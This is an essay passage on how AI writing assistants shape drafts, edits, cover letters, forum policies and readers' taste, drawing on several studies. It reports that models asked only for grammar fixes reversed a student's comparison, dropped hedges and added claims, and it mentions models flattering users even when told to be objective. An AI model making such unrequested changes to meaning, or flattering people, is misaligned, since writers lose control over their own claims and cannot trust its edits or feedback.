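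We have the least evidence about inexperience in writing itself. Sommers's students stopped revising when a text had come easily, which suggests they would accept a fluent draft sooner than her experienced writers. But none of these experiments gave novice and experienced writers the same generated drafts and compared their opinions with those of good editors.

Such a comparison would have to look at particular faults, because someone like the resident may notice some and miss others. The resident has never written to a council before, but knows the 14 bus better than most councillors do. They will probably notice at once if the chatbot gets the time of the last bus wrong, but they may not notice if it leaves out the request for a later bus, because every sentence still in the letter is true.

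## Polish and precision: what changes when a model edits a text

A request for a later bus can also disappear during an edit. Suppose the resident writes their own rough letter about the 14 bus and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. Correcting "shud" does no harm, but the chatbot may also drop, strengthen or reverse a claim, and the edited passage will read as smoothly as the text around it.

### A cover letter before and after

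Lira and colleagues use a letter from Taylor, an applicant for a customer service representative job, to illustrate the AI writing tool from their experiments. The letter opens with a 61-word sentence and mentions "extensive experience" and a "passion for delivering outstanding support". The tool cut the letter from 173 words to 114 and the opening sentence to 11, and put Taylor's strengths in a short list with headings.

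The rewrite is much easier to skim, but it contains no new facts about Taylor. Neither version names an employer, gives a date or describes anything Taylor has done for a customer. Both mention skill with customer relationship management software (programs that track a company's dealings with its customers). An employer could test that skill, though neither names a program.

The tool also changed one of the claims. Taylor's original phrase, "consistently worked to meet and exceed customer expectations", describes effort. The tool's version, "Consistently meeting and exceeding customer expectations", claims results. If an interviewer asks for evidence of those results, Taylor may not have much to offer.

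Here is a more precise letter, in which all the facts are fictional:

> I am applying for the customer service job. I have answered the phone at Northgate Furniture for three years, taking about 50 calls a day. About 30 of those used to be about late deliveries. Last March I noticed that a third of those callers only wanted a new delivery date. I asked the warehouse to text it to them, and we now get about 20 such calls. I log every call in Salesforce. My manager, Dana Reed, can tell you more.

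With the same subject line, greeting and signature as the others, it is the shortest of the three:

| | Taylor's letter | AI rewrite | Precise version |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words | 173 | 114 | 92 |
| Words in the opening sentence | 61 | 11 | 8 |
| Employers named | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dates and lengths of time | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Figures about the work | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Programs named | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Problems Taylor solved | 0 | 0 | 1 |

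A chatbot could have written the precise letter from Taylor's notes. It could also have asked the questions that would produce such notes, but only Taylor could answer them. It is good that the tool didn't fill the gaps itself, because that would have put false claims in a letter with Taylor's name on it.

Precision is also a risk for Taylor, because an employer can ring the furniture shop or ask why the calls didn't fall further. Someone who has never had a job has no such story and may prefer a letter that hides this. People wrote vague cover letters for that reason long before chatbots existed.

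Lira and colleagues designed the tool to apply five principles of professional writing, which concern brevity, readability, navigation, formatting and making it easy to respond. Their raters scored letters on the same principles. Participants rewrote letters that the researchers gave them, so they had no facts of their own to add. Their scores therefore mainly measure polish, whatever they learned from the tool.

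### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give an example of a much worse change. A university student had written an opinion piece about self-driving cars, and the researchers asked Claude Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, to revise it for grammar. These are the main changes to two of its sentences:

| | Student's version | After the grammar edit |
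|:---|:---|:---|
| The transition | It would cause "lingering tension" | It would cause tension and last "until production costs are reduced" |
| The comparison | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| The conclusion | Perhaps America is not ready | America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently |

In both versions the word "since" makes the comparison a reason for the conclusion. Writing $B$ for the benefits and $D$ for the drawbacks, the student argued

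$$B \le D, \text{ so America is perhaps not ready}$$

and the edited version argues

$$D \le B, \text{ so America is not ready}$$

The student's reason supports the conclusion, but the new one counts against it, because a country has less reason to wait if the drawbacks there don't outweigh the benefits.

The model replaced "perks" and "cons" with "benefits" and "drawbacks", which are sensible formal equivalents, but it also swapped their places. The new words would have done no harm in the original order. The student's two sentences had no grammatical mistakes, so the best response to the request would have been to leave them alone.

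The loss of "perhaps" is easier to miss. The student was unsure, but the edited version makes them seem sure. The edit also adds the claim about production costs. Someone checking only the grammar would accept all of these changes, since every sentence is correct. To catch the reversal, the student would have to check whether one half of the sentence still supports the other.

Other edits in the same study removed substance without contradicting the original. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including the harm to other parts of the economy, before supporting them. Asked for a general revision, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion and the arguments for it but reduced the objections to an admission that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. A reader who drives for a living would no longer see any sign that the writer had thought about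 drivers, though an editor might defend the revision as a tighter opinion piece.

Another student joked that the cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand on the ideas, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the joke and added that widespread use of the cars has a "complex dual potential", a claim nobody could dispute because it doesn't commit the writer to anything.

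### How far edits move a text

The three examples come from a larger test. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to the three models to compare the models' revisions with the students' own. They separately asked the models for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion, and a completion of the essay from its first paragraph.

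The researchers measured changes in meaning with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models' edits moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, to a region where none of the students' essays had been.

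The models also changed the wording much more than the students did. On a scale where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 in its general revisions. The models' general revisions had 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the first drafts. When students revised their own work, such changes were usually under 5%.

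These results are less alarming for someone who only wants their commas fixed, because the "minimal" edits came from an instruction to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. A model that rewrote everything was therefore following its instructions.

Second, in the main comparison even the grammar edits came with the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model told to correct the grammar while holding a note about weak evidence has reason to do more than correct the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the grammar edits without the comments, and the average shift in meaning was only about a third as large:

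| Model | Shift with expert comments | Shift without them |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |

An average shift can't show how many of the 86 conclusions changed. A reversed comparison may barely move the average, since the sentence keeps nearly the same words. All three models were small, and larger or newer models probably make fewer outright reversals.

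Fourie's view that wording is often fine to hand over to a model still holds fairly well for plain corrections, but less well for requests such as "make this better", where the model has to decide what would be better. A resident who wants only the spelling fixed should probably say so, and still check afterwards that the edited text mentions the 14 bus, midnight and the hospital shift.

### When the model writes most of the essay

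Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, and the other 45 wrote without one. Of the 55, 28 used the chatbot lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of the text.

Among these heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase. If 20 in every 100 unaided essays had taken no side, for example, about 34 in every 100 essays by heavy users would have done so.

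The chatbot may well have caused this. A model asked only whether money leads to happiness has no information about the user's opinion, and a balanced answer is a safe one. But although participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, they chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions on the question beforehand, so they can't tell whether those who submitted neutral essays had an opinion that the essay left out or had none.

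Heavy users rated their essays as somewhat less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but they were about as satisfied with them. They seem to have noticed that something was missing without minding very much, at least in an essay they were paid eight dollars to write.

### Fluent essays and what they leave out

Comparisons of whole essays show a similar loss of the writer's attitude. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) brings together five studies by Hyland and Kevin Jiang of the same set of essays, 145 by British university students and 145 by ChatGPT, on topics such as transport, boxing and the lottery. Hyland and Jiang counted the words and phrases that writers use to organise an argument, show how sure they are, and address the reader.

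ChatGPT's essays were well organised and used a wider vocabulary. They relied on phrases such as "moreover" and "this essay will", and on abstract ones such as "the role of", much like the earlier sentence about the "vital role" of public transport. The students used more hedges (such as "perhaps", which disappeared from the self-driving-car essay) and more boosters, which express confidence. They also asked more questions and sometimes broke off to comment on their own argument, which ChatGPT almost never did.

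Hyland concludes that ChatGPT is fluent but weak at persuasion. The evidence for fluency is strong, but the counts don't fully support the claim about persuasion. "I firmly believe that buses matter" expresses a strong attitude but has no more substance than the sentence about the "vital role". Hyland treats "it is important to note" as a sign of reasoning, but many editors would delete it. The essays also came from an older version of ChatGPT, given only a plain request for a batch of essays on each topic, so they show what the tool produced when the user contributed almost nothing.

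His warning to teachers still holds. If they give most of the marks for clear structure and smooth links between paragraphs, a generated essay will score well, however little the student understood.

Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (2025), in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, tested how readers react to texts written with a chatbot's help on a Swedish university course. First-year computer science students had to write a short report evaluating a piece of technology. They could write it alone, write a draft and have a chatbot help revise it, or have a chatbot write a draft and then revise or approve it. Of the 166 students on the course, 118 took part. Several classmates rated each report without knowing how its author had produced it.

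Chatbot-drafted reports scored about 0.55 points higher than unaided ones on a five-point scale of how well written they were, and the true difference probably lies between 0.17 and 0.97. Classmates didn't find them clearly easier to read or give them clearly higher marks overall. They rated the writers' competence and use of concepts slightly lower, though chance could easily explain that.

These readers seem to have noticed the polish without mistaking it for knowledge. Taking the same course probably helped, because they could tell whether a report used the course's concepts correctly. However, they correctly identified only 34% of the reports that a chatbot had drafted, about what they would have achieved by guessing among the three options.

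Students' scores differed little in a supervised exam on the same concepts, held the day after the report was due. The averages out of 26 were 18.6 for students who had written alone, 18.8 for those who had revised with a chatbot and 18.1 for those who had started from a chatbot's draft. Differences in final grades were also too uncertain to draw much from. Students chose their own method, and Tärning and colleagues suspect that some who started from a chatbot's draft cared less about a compulsory course outside their main subject.

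### What a good letter used to tell an employer

Classmates could check the reports against what they had learned. An employer reading a stranger's cover letter has less to check it against, and may take a careful letter as a sign of a careful worker. Economists call such a sign a *signal*, and it is useful only if good candidates produce it more often than bad ones.

Some invented numbers show how a signal weakens. Suppose 50 people apply for a job and 10 of them would do it well. Eight of those 10 write a letter tailored to the job, but only eight of the other 40 take the trouble. An employer who picks a tailored letter then has an even chance of finding a good worker:

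$$\frac{8}{8+8} = 50\%$$

If a chatbot makes tailoring easy, perhaps nine of the good candidates and 30 of the others will do it:

$$\frac{9}{9+30} \approx 23\%$$

That is hardly better than picking someone at random, which gives a 20% chance. None of the candidates has become any worse.

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter to fit the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied more than five million letters from the months before and after.

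They measured tailoring by how much a letter's vocabulary overlapped with the job advertisement's. Rare words counted for more than common ones. Among $N$ documents, each use of a word that appears in $n$ of them has the weight

$$\log\left(\frac{N}{1+n}\right)$$

In a collection of a million documents, a word that appears in half of them, such as "experience", would have a weight of about 0.7. A word that appears in only a thousand, such as the name of a specialised program, would have one of about 6.9.

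Before applicants had the AI writing button, a cover letter that was one standard deviation more tailored than average was 17% more likely to win the job. Using the button raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped people whose letters had been the least tailored. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell which applicants had used it, so a tailored letter no longer reliably showed that someone had studied the advertisement.

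Employers began to rely more on freelancers' past work. The link between replies and the site's reputation score, which is based on earlier jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no earlier jobs on the site and might once have made up for that with a careful letter. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, so any loss to newcomers was probably offset by gains for other freelancers.

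Other things could have contributed to the change, including OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month before the button appeared. Overlap in vocabulary is also a crude measure of thought, since an applicant could score well by copying the advertisement. But employers learned much less from it after April than they had before.

Most freelancers sent the generated letter almost unchanged. A freelancer was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing a letter than they usually did. The editing may have improved the letter, or freelancers may have edited more carefully when the job suited them.

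Help with polish doesn't always mislead employers. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and colleagues with an older kind of tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. The tool helped people get work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. Spelling mistakes had apparently put employers off people who could do the job. This fits Cowgill and colleagues' findings about applicants from non-English-speaking countries.

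### Complicated prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi's study of preprints, which Fourie cites for its figures on output, also looked at how the papers were written. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of the prose with the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

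A lower score means longer words and sentences, which the researchers treated as more complex writing. The formula does not measure meaning. Counting the syllables in numbers as they are read aloud, the resident's sentence about the 14 bus scores about 57. The sentence about the "vital role" of public transport scores about 43, so the emptier sentence is more complex by this measure.

Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers that seemed to involve AI, the more complex ones were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

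It seems that reviewers could once take sophisticated prose as a rough sign of good work, but now have to examine the work itself. This takes longer, and they have more papers to examine. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude instead that complex AI prose often disguises weak science, but reviewers gave papers with such prose lower scores, so it can't have hidden the weakness very well.

The results may also reflect careless use of AI more than AI in general. The detection method compared the words in a paper's abstract with those a language model tends to use, so it would often miss authors who had edited the output heavily. The papers it caught probably include many whose authors had changed little. The study also can't show that AI caused the reversal, and it ended before the current models existed.

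### LessWrong's rules for newcomers

When readers can't judge a text by its polish, they may decide not to read anything that sounds like AI. LessWrong, the forum where Samoilov posted his essays, bans AI-generated text in first-time writers' submissions. Its moderators review every newcomer's post before it appears. When they introduced the rule, they had only a few minutes for each post, and one said four or five AI-written posts were arriving a day.

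A commenter who speaks English as a second language objected to the rule. They had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, but still used a chatbot to check their grammar and technical terms. They said the ideas were entirely their own. A moderator agreed that the rule was sad for such writers, but said moderators had no time to investigate each case. The moderator added that AI-assisted prose was often so unpleasant to read that "we just bounce off". Another non-native speaker replied that writers can risk grammatical errors or ask a friend to check the draft.

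In a 2026 update, LessWrong extended stricter rules to everyone. AI-written text in a post must now go in a labelled block, and so must a person's own text if a model has edited it substantially. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector. Light edits and using a chatbot for research are still fine.

The moderators give reasons close to the concerns about editing earlier in this section. They say models rephrase sentences, add qualifications and swap words in ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing. If a reader then asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may reread it and find that they aren't. One user proposed letting people declare that they stood behind every word. A moderator replied that people, including some of the site's most respected contributors, had turned out to be surprisingly bad at judging this.

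Some people used AI help well. One established researcher said he dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. The moderators looked at four posts he had written with substantial AI help and found nothing wrong with them, and their detector gave all four a score of zero. He had started with a full spoken draft and already knew what his own writing sounded like, and a newcomer may have neither advantage.

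The EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in effective altruism, chose to inform readers instead. It had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026 it has been trying out automatic labels based on a detector's score. Patient readers can carry on past a label, but many people will presumably take it as a reason to stop.

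### How a beginner loses criticism

Beginners often can't see what is wrong with a draft, so they depend on other people to tell them. An AI edit can deprive them of this help in two ways. Some readers will be impressed, see nothing to correct, and say that it looks good. Others, like Mills, will suspect AI and stop reading, and the writer may never hear why.

Even a reader who is willing to help may find little to criticise in the letter about the "vital role" of public transport, and will probably send only a polite thank-you. If the resident instead asks for the 14 bus to run until midnight, a councillor can object that few people finish work at the hospital on a Friday night, or suggest moving the last bus to 11.45. Either reply teaches the resident something about the argument.

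Criticism is also less useful when it concerns a choice the writer didn't make. A teacher might tell the student whose comparison the model reversed that the conclusion doesn't follow. If the student hadn't noticed the change, they would look for a mistake in their reasoning when the mistake was in the edit. The teacher would also have the wrong idea of what the student needed to learn.

The reader may have used AI as well. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector had classed as fully AI-generated. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to raise a problem with clarity, so an author who received only AI-generated reviews would hear about such problems less often. The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13.

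None of these studies measured how much criticism beginners lose, and rough drafts can also miss out on useful criticism, because readers often correct bad spelling and go no further. Sommers's students thought of revising as fixing words, and they may have learned that from teachers who marked their work that way. The resident's original letter might come back with a circle round "shud" and no comment about the bus. If so, having a chatbot correct only the spelling would make useful criticism more likely.

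## Can taste be learned by reading and choosing?

Beginners who get little criticism from other people might still learn from the drafts. A chatbot can write five versions of the letter about the 14 bus in under a minute, and the resident has to pick one. If picking trains taste, handing over the drafting harms the resident much less than Mills and Samoilov fear. But picking may not train taste, in which case someone could choose between drafts for years without getting better at it.

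A direct test would have some beginners write and others choose between drafts for several months, then ask both groups to judge unfamiliar texts. No such test seems to exist, so the evidence comes from memory experiments, classroom studies, and comparisons of expert and lay readers.

### Producing words and remembering them

In a classic memory experiment, some people read the words "winter" and "snow" together, while others see "winter" followed by "s _ _ _" and complete the second word. Those who complete the word usually remember it better. *The generation effect* (2007), Bertsch and colleagues' review of 86 studies, put the advantage at 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who produced the words would do better than about 66% of those who read them.

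The advantage varies a lot with the task. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) reports that Bertsch and colleagues found an advantage of 0.64 when the test came more than a day later, but only 0.09 when people had more than 50 items to learn. A larger review by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, also found that the advantage fell with longer lists, but less sharply, from 0.88 for up to 25 items to 0.63 for more than 50.

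Schindler and Richter's own review of whole texts found an advantage of 0.41, which extra study time didn't explain. Participants filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences back in order, so they produced exactly the text that the other participants had read rather than composing their own.

Writing about a subject also helps pupils learn it. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, combined studies of pupils from Grades 1 to 12 and found that it improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations.

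None of these experiments measures taste. Someone who completes "snow" doesn't have to decide whether it is the best word, because the experimenter has already chosen it. A pupil who writes about photosynthesis and then does better in a biology test has learned some biology, but may be no better at telling a strong paragraph from a weak one. The experiments do suggest that a resident who writes their own letter will remember its reasons better when a councillor rings to ask about them.

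Choosing can also involve some of the work of writing. Fourie's model includes a step he calls reconstruction. He argues that a chatbot supplies only words, so the reader has to rebuild the argument from them before judging it. Suppose one version of the bus letter opens with the hospital and another with the timetable. A resident who works out what each order would make a councillor think is doing part of a writer's job, which isn't true of a resident who just picks the version that sounds nicer.

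### Hume's critics and the key in the barrel

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the best-known argument that people can learn taste without producing anything. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste some wine. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

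Hume thought a good critic notices small things like these and gets better at it through practice and comparison. By practice he mainly meant studying many works of one kind and returning to each, because a first impression is hurried and confused. He warned that some "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Comparison matters because people who know only crude work will admire it.

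In Hume's account, a critic doesn't have to make wine or write poems to judge them well, and many good editors have never published a novel. If Hume is right, Samoilov's tennis comparison applies to playing well but not to recognising good play.

But a resident choosing between five chatbot drafts gets rather poor practice by Hume's standards. The drafts come from one model and tend to resemble each other, which leaves little to compare. The resident may also choose after a single quick reading. And no later test shows whether the choice was right, as emptying the barrel did in Hume's example. If the council ignores the letter, the resident won't learn whether another version would have worked, and so can't correct their taste.

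The narrow range may matter even when all the drafts are good. RM Compare's *The State of Learning by Evaluating* describes research in which students who were given only high-quality work sometimes rated excellent examples as average, while students who were given only poor work were less able to say what an improvement would look like. RM Compare has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for comparing students' work, but the finding fits Hume's account. A beginner who reads only polished AI drafts might become less able to judge their quality.

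### What students learn by comparing texts

In a small study, *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* (2018), Bouwer and colleagues had international business students spend 30 minutes assessing other students' essays before writing their own. Some judged each essay against a list of criteria, while others compared essays and chose the better one. The students who compared essays commented more on content and structure. Any improvement in their own writing was small enough to be due to chance.

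Stuulen, Bouwer and van den Bergh (2024), in *Effects of a Comparative Feedback Method on how Students use Peer Feedback*, found much the same in secondary schools. Pupils who assessed texts without comparing them gave more feedback on surface features, such as wording and spelling, than pupils who compared texts, and that feedback was more specific. The quality of the texts didn't differ between the two groups.

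Reading sample texts one at a time may teach pupils as much as comparing them. In *Learning from Compa(i)ring Exemplars*, Mombaers and colleagues gave sample texts to 77 pupils in Grade 11 and tested what they knew about argumentative writing. The pupils learned from the samples, but those who compared them didn't learn more than those who read them one at a time.

These results are modest but fairly encouraging for people who want to learn taste by reading. Sommers's students hardly looked beyond the words in their drafts, and half an hour of comparing essays seems to move students' attention towards the argument. But a student can comment on the structure of an essay and still be wrong about it. The students' own writing didn't clearly improve, but this is weaker evidence against comparison than it looks, because taste may improve long before writing does. Glass's beginners, for example,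 spent years with taste that was ahead of their work.

The students in these studies also had to explain their opinions to someone, which people choosing between chatbot drafts are not asked to do.

### Seven faults that professional writers find

The way language models are trained gives another reason to doubt that people learn much by choosing between whole drafts. Companies show people two of a model's answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to adjust the model. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu point out that the two answers may differ in many ways and may both be bad, so the choice reveals little about what to fix. They add that people tend to choose longer answers, which encourages models to pad and embellish.

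Human learners face a similar difficulty. A resident who prefers one letter to another may not know whether they liked its opening, its length or its tone.

Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore asked writers to edit AI prose instead of choosing between samples. Eight writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing, or studying for one, edited 200 paragraphs and labelled each problem in their own words. They produced about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven. Here they are with invented examples from a story about the bus:

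| Fault | What it means | Example |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Cliché | A phrase worn out by overuse | The bus was the lifeblood of the town |
| Unnecessary exposition | Telling readers what they already know or can infer | She had missed the last bus, so there were no more buses |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | Night draped its velvet cloak over the weary, waiting nurses |
| Poor sentence structure | Sentences that run on or don't connect | The shift ended and the bus had gone and it was dark and she walked |
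| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a reader needs particulars | She faced various transport difficulties |
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Words that are clumsy or slightly wrong | She seemed to be in a state of having missed the bus |
| Tense inconsistency | Moving between past and present for no reason | She left the ward and sees the bus pull away |

Eighteen writers then used the list to edit 1,057 paragraphs by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and the writers made 8,035 edits, or about one every 27 words, even though the researchers had told the models to be original and avoid clichés. None of the three models wrote clearly better than the others.

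The writers knew they were editing AI prose, which may have made them look harder for faults. They would probably have changed a lot in other people's paragraphs too. The models date from 2024.

A beginner could still learn a lot from a list like this, because it names faults they may only sense. Someone who vaguely dislikes the letter about the "vital role" of public transport can now say that it lacks specific detail. But most of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the list is about prose. It has no entry for a false claim, a weak reason or a missing request, so a resident could remove all seven faults from a letter and still forget to ask for a later bus.

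### Experts and lay readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers, nearly all from MFA programmes, with three AI models to find out what trained readers notice. The writers and models each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. They all worked from the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work and a detailed summary of the intended content. Readers then chose the better of two unlabelled passages, one human and one AI.

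When three of the expert writers judged each pair, the majority preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs, compared with 44% when five lay readers judged. The lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" The experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed how the narrator's point of view or an image affected the meaning. One expert admired a passage for its idiosyncratic voice, while a lay reader preferred the other passage in the pair because they had to reread the first.

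Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report what appears to be the same contest with a much larger panel of 516 lay readers. They give the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences look more extreme than they are. If readers choose the AI passage in a share $p$ of pairs, and each pair contains one passage of each kind, the odds ratio is

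$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The experts' odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as about an eightfold preference for human writing. Solving for $p$ gives 0.27, so the experts chose the human passage about 73 times in 100. The table gives the other results in the same form, including those for a model that the researchers had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on each author's complete works:

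| AI passage written by | Experts who preferred it | Lay readers who preferred it |
|:---|---:|---:|
| An ordinary model with instructions | 27% | 57% |
| A model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

Something in the ordinary AI passages clearly put trained readers off, and most lay readers missed it or didn't mind. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies. Average readers preferred AI writing even to work by canonical authors such as Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers.

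The lay readers hardly agreed with each other, so we can't conclude that they have bad taste. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts. The experts, mostly young writers from a few American programmes, may agree more because they notice more, or because their courses taught them to like the same things.

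Ease of reading is also a much greater merit in a letter than in literary fiction. The councillor who opens the resident's letter is a lay reader with other letters to get through, and would probably appreciate short sentences. But the resident may judge the argument by the same test, and assume that a letter that is easy to follow makes a good case.

Interviews by Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that even people with years of training can reward fluency when their job is to choose. The researchers showed 21 of the writers cases in which they had preferred an AI passage. One realised that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen what was easier over what was new. Many said they had lost confidence in their taste. Perhaps they shouldn't have, since most of their colleagues also preferred the fine-tuned passages, which may have been better.

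### Is detecting AI text the same as judging it?

Some readers have become very good at recognising AI prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a person or a model. When five readers who often used AI for writing judged 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one. Four other readers, who never used AI or used it only for other things, did little better than chance on a first set of 60 but were quite confident in their answers.

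Spending time with AI drafts doesn't seem to be enough to develop taste. The five were not typical users, as most were professional editors or writers. The researchers found four of them by giving a demanding test to ten people who all edited AI text and used AI often, and only those four passed. Writing experience wasn't enough either, since three of the four unsuccessful readers did some writing or editing for a living.

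Russell and colleagues also asked readers to identify who had written each article, not to judge its quality. Some of the clues had nothing to do with quality. About two-thirds of the articles by two of the models mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, which helps identify an article as AI-written but doesn't make it worse. The readers also treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI and small mistakes as a sign of a person, though an editor would fix those mistakes.

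Other clues the readers complained of were closer to taste: vague, optimistic endings, quotations that all sounded alike, and explanations that went on too long. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's contest, the more confidently a detection program classed a passage from a model without fine-tuning as AI, the less experts liked it. The number of clichés explained about 16% of that link. Lay readers didn't mark passages down for sounding like AI. When the model had been fine-tuned, the program missed 97% of its passages, and experts no longer marked them down for the remaining signs of AI.

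Detecting AI text therefore overlaps with judging writing as long as models share a few bad habits, and the overlap shrinks as they lose those habits. One of Russell and colleagues' five readers had learned to associate slang and contractions with human writers. When a newer model started using them, this reader failed to identify any of the 30 AI articles in the last set. Someone who has learned why vague endings are weak can still apply that knowledge to any text, including their own.

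### Can people who write badly judge well?

When LessWrong's users discussed its first policy on AI writing, one suggested that the forum should accept any AI-written post that was good enough. Another replied that people who can't write well "usually can't discern well either", and that the AI-written posts people submitted were much worse than the human ones. If this is true, beginners are poorly suited to choosing which text is good.

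The contest between writers and models fits the remark, since trained writers judged differently from lay readers and agreed with each other more. But it doesn't test the remark, because nobody measured how well the lay readers could write, and the writers had also read more and studied literature for longer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon chose writers as judges because they assumed that a good writer is likely to be a good reader. A proper test would measure how well the same people write and how well they judge writing.

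LessWrong's moderators also see a misleading sample. Suppose 100 people who write badly each ask a chatbot for a post, and 60 of them can tell that the result is poor. If those 60 discard their posts and the other 40 submit theirs, every bad writer the moderators see will also have bad judgement. The remark could describe the submissions fairly and still be wrong about most people who write badly.

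There are exceptions in both directions. Samoilov's mother judges English prose better than she writes it. Another LessWrong user dictated about two-thirds of a long series of posts and had Claude turn the recordings into prose. They first reported that the results were about as good as their normal writing, but later decided the texts were "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence. Because they already understood the ideas fairly well, they had missed how little the posts would explain to anyone else.

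The experienced writers Sommers studied had learned to imagine a reader who knew less than they did and didn't yet agree with them. A bad writer may be able to read someone else's text this way, because they are that reader. It is much harder with a chatbot's version of their own idea, because they can fill any gap from memory without noticing. The resident, for example, knows when the hospital shift ends and may not notice that the time is missing from the letter.

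### Would better models make taste unnecessary?

Spelling checkers made spelling less important, and better models might make some kinds of taste less important too. Experts already preferred the fine-tuned passages, which came from a 2024 model and cost a median of 81 dollars per author to produce. Current models are much stronger. A beginner may soon have little need to recognise purple prose or a stray change of tense, because few drafts will contain either.

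But the contest tested only part of what a writer does. The instructions set out what each passage had to contain, so the writers and the models only had to decide how to tell it. In the imitation of the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, the narrator had to buy a television and video recorder on September 11 and watch the footage again and again. Someone had also already decided which authors were worth imitating. The resident has no such instructions, and the hardest part of the letter is working out that it should be about the hospital shift. A model could help by asking questions, but the resident would still have to recognise which answer mattered.

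Models can also criticise drafts, which might supply some of the feedback that choosing lacks. In Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's study, experts preferred AI paragraphs edited by a model over unedited ones, though they liked those edited by professional writers best. The 2026 results are less encouraging. Naveed and Fain found some flattery even in a model told to be objective, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely than people to mention unclear writing. Newer models may do better on both counts, but a beginner who gets two sensible suggestions that conflict still has to choose between them.

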